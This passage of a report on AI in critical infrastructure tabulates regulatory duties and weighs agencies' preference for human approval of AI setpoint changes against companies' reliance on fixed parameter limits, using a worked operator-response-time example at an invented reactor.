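| AI Act, listed infrastructure | Binding law; high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 | Mainly the supplier |
| EU guidelines on classification | Draft advice | The supplier still has to classify its product |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 | The manufacturer |
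| US and UK nuclear licences | Binding | The licence holder |
| Joint nuclear paper of 2024 | Advice | Nobody by law |
| NIST's infrastructure profile | In preparation | Nobody by law |
| US grid reliability standards | Binding | The grid company |

### The dispute over closed-loop control

The agencies advise limiting active control without a person involved, but ENEOS, Aramco and Google have let AI change settings in working plants. The agencies do not call for a ban, and the companies say they kept fixed limits or existing safety systems around their AI. The remaining disagreement is about ordinary five-minute adjustments. The agencies would generally prefer that a person approve them, but the companies have decided that this is unnecessary.

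The agencies' best argument is that a person who checks a harmful proposal before it reaches the plant has a chance to stop it. In closed-loop mode, the operator has to notice the problem, find its cause and take over while the process keeps moving. Fixed limits reduce the danger, but only for the hazards that engineers anticipated when they set them.

The companies' best argument is that approval may add little protection. A person approving hundreds of changes a day will not examine each one closely, and in experiments on other kinds of work, people often accepted wrong advice. A plant that is safe only when its operators catch bad proposals has a serious weakness, whether or not changes need approval. Parameter limits protect the plant even when operators are busy, provided the plant stays safe at the worst combination of values the limits allow.

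The companies have the stronger case for slow processes with a few well-understood settings. The agencies' argument is stronger where conditions can change quickly, where the AI controls many connected settings, or where a language model responds to a fault that nobody has simulated. The companies' published records contain too little evidence from experience to show where the boundary between these cases lies.

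A plant can still calculate how long its operators would have to respond to a fault. At the invented reactor, a fault that heats the vessel by 0.5 °C a minute takes 26 minutes to go from 82 °C to the trip point at 95 °C, which is enough time for an alert crew to respond. At 10 °C a minute it takes 78 seconds, less than the 114 seconds that the quickest operator in the air-separation training experiment needed to take over from a faulty algorithm. The company should therefore not count on supervision for the faster fault, and closed-loop mode would be acceptable only if the limits and the safety system were sufficient on their own.
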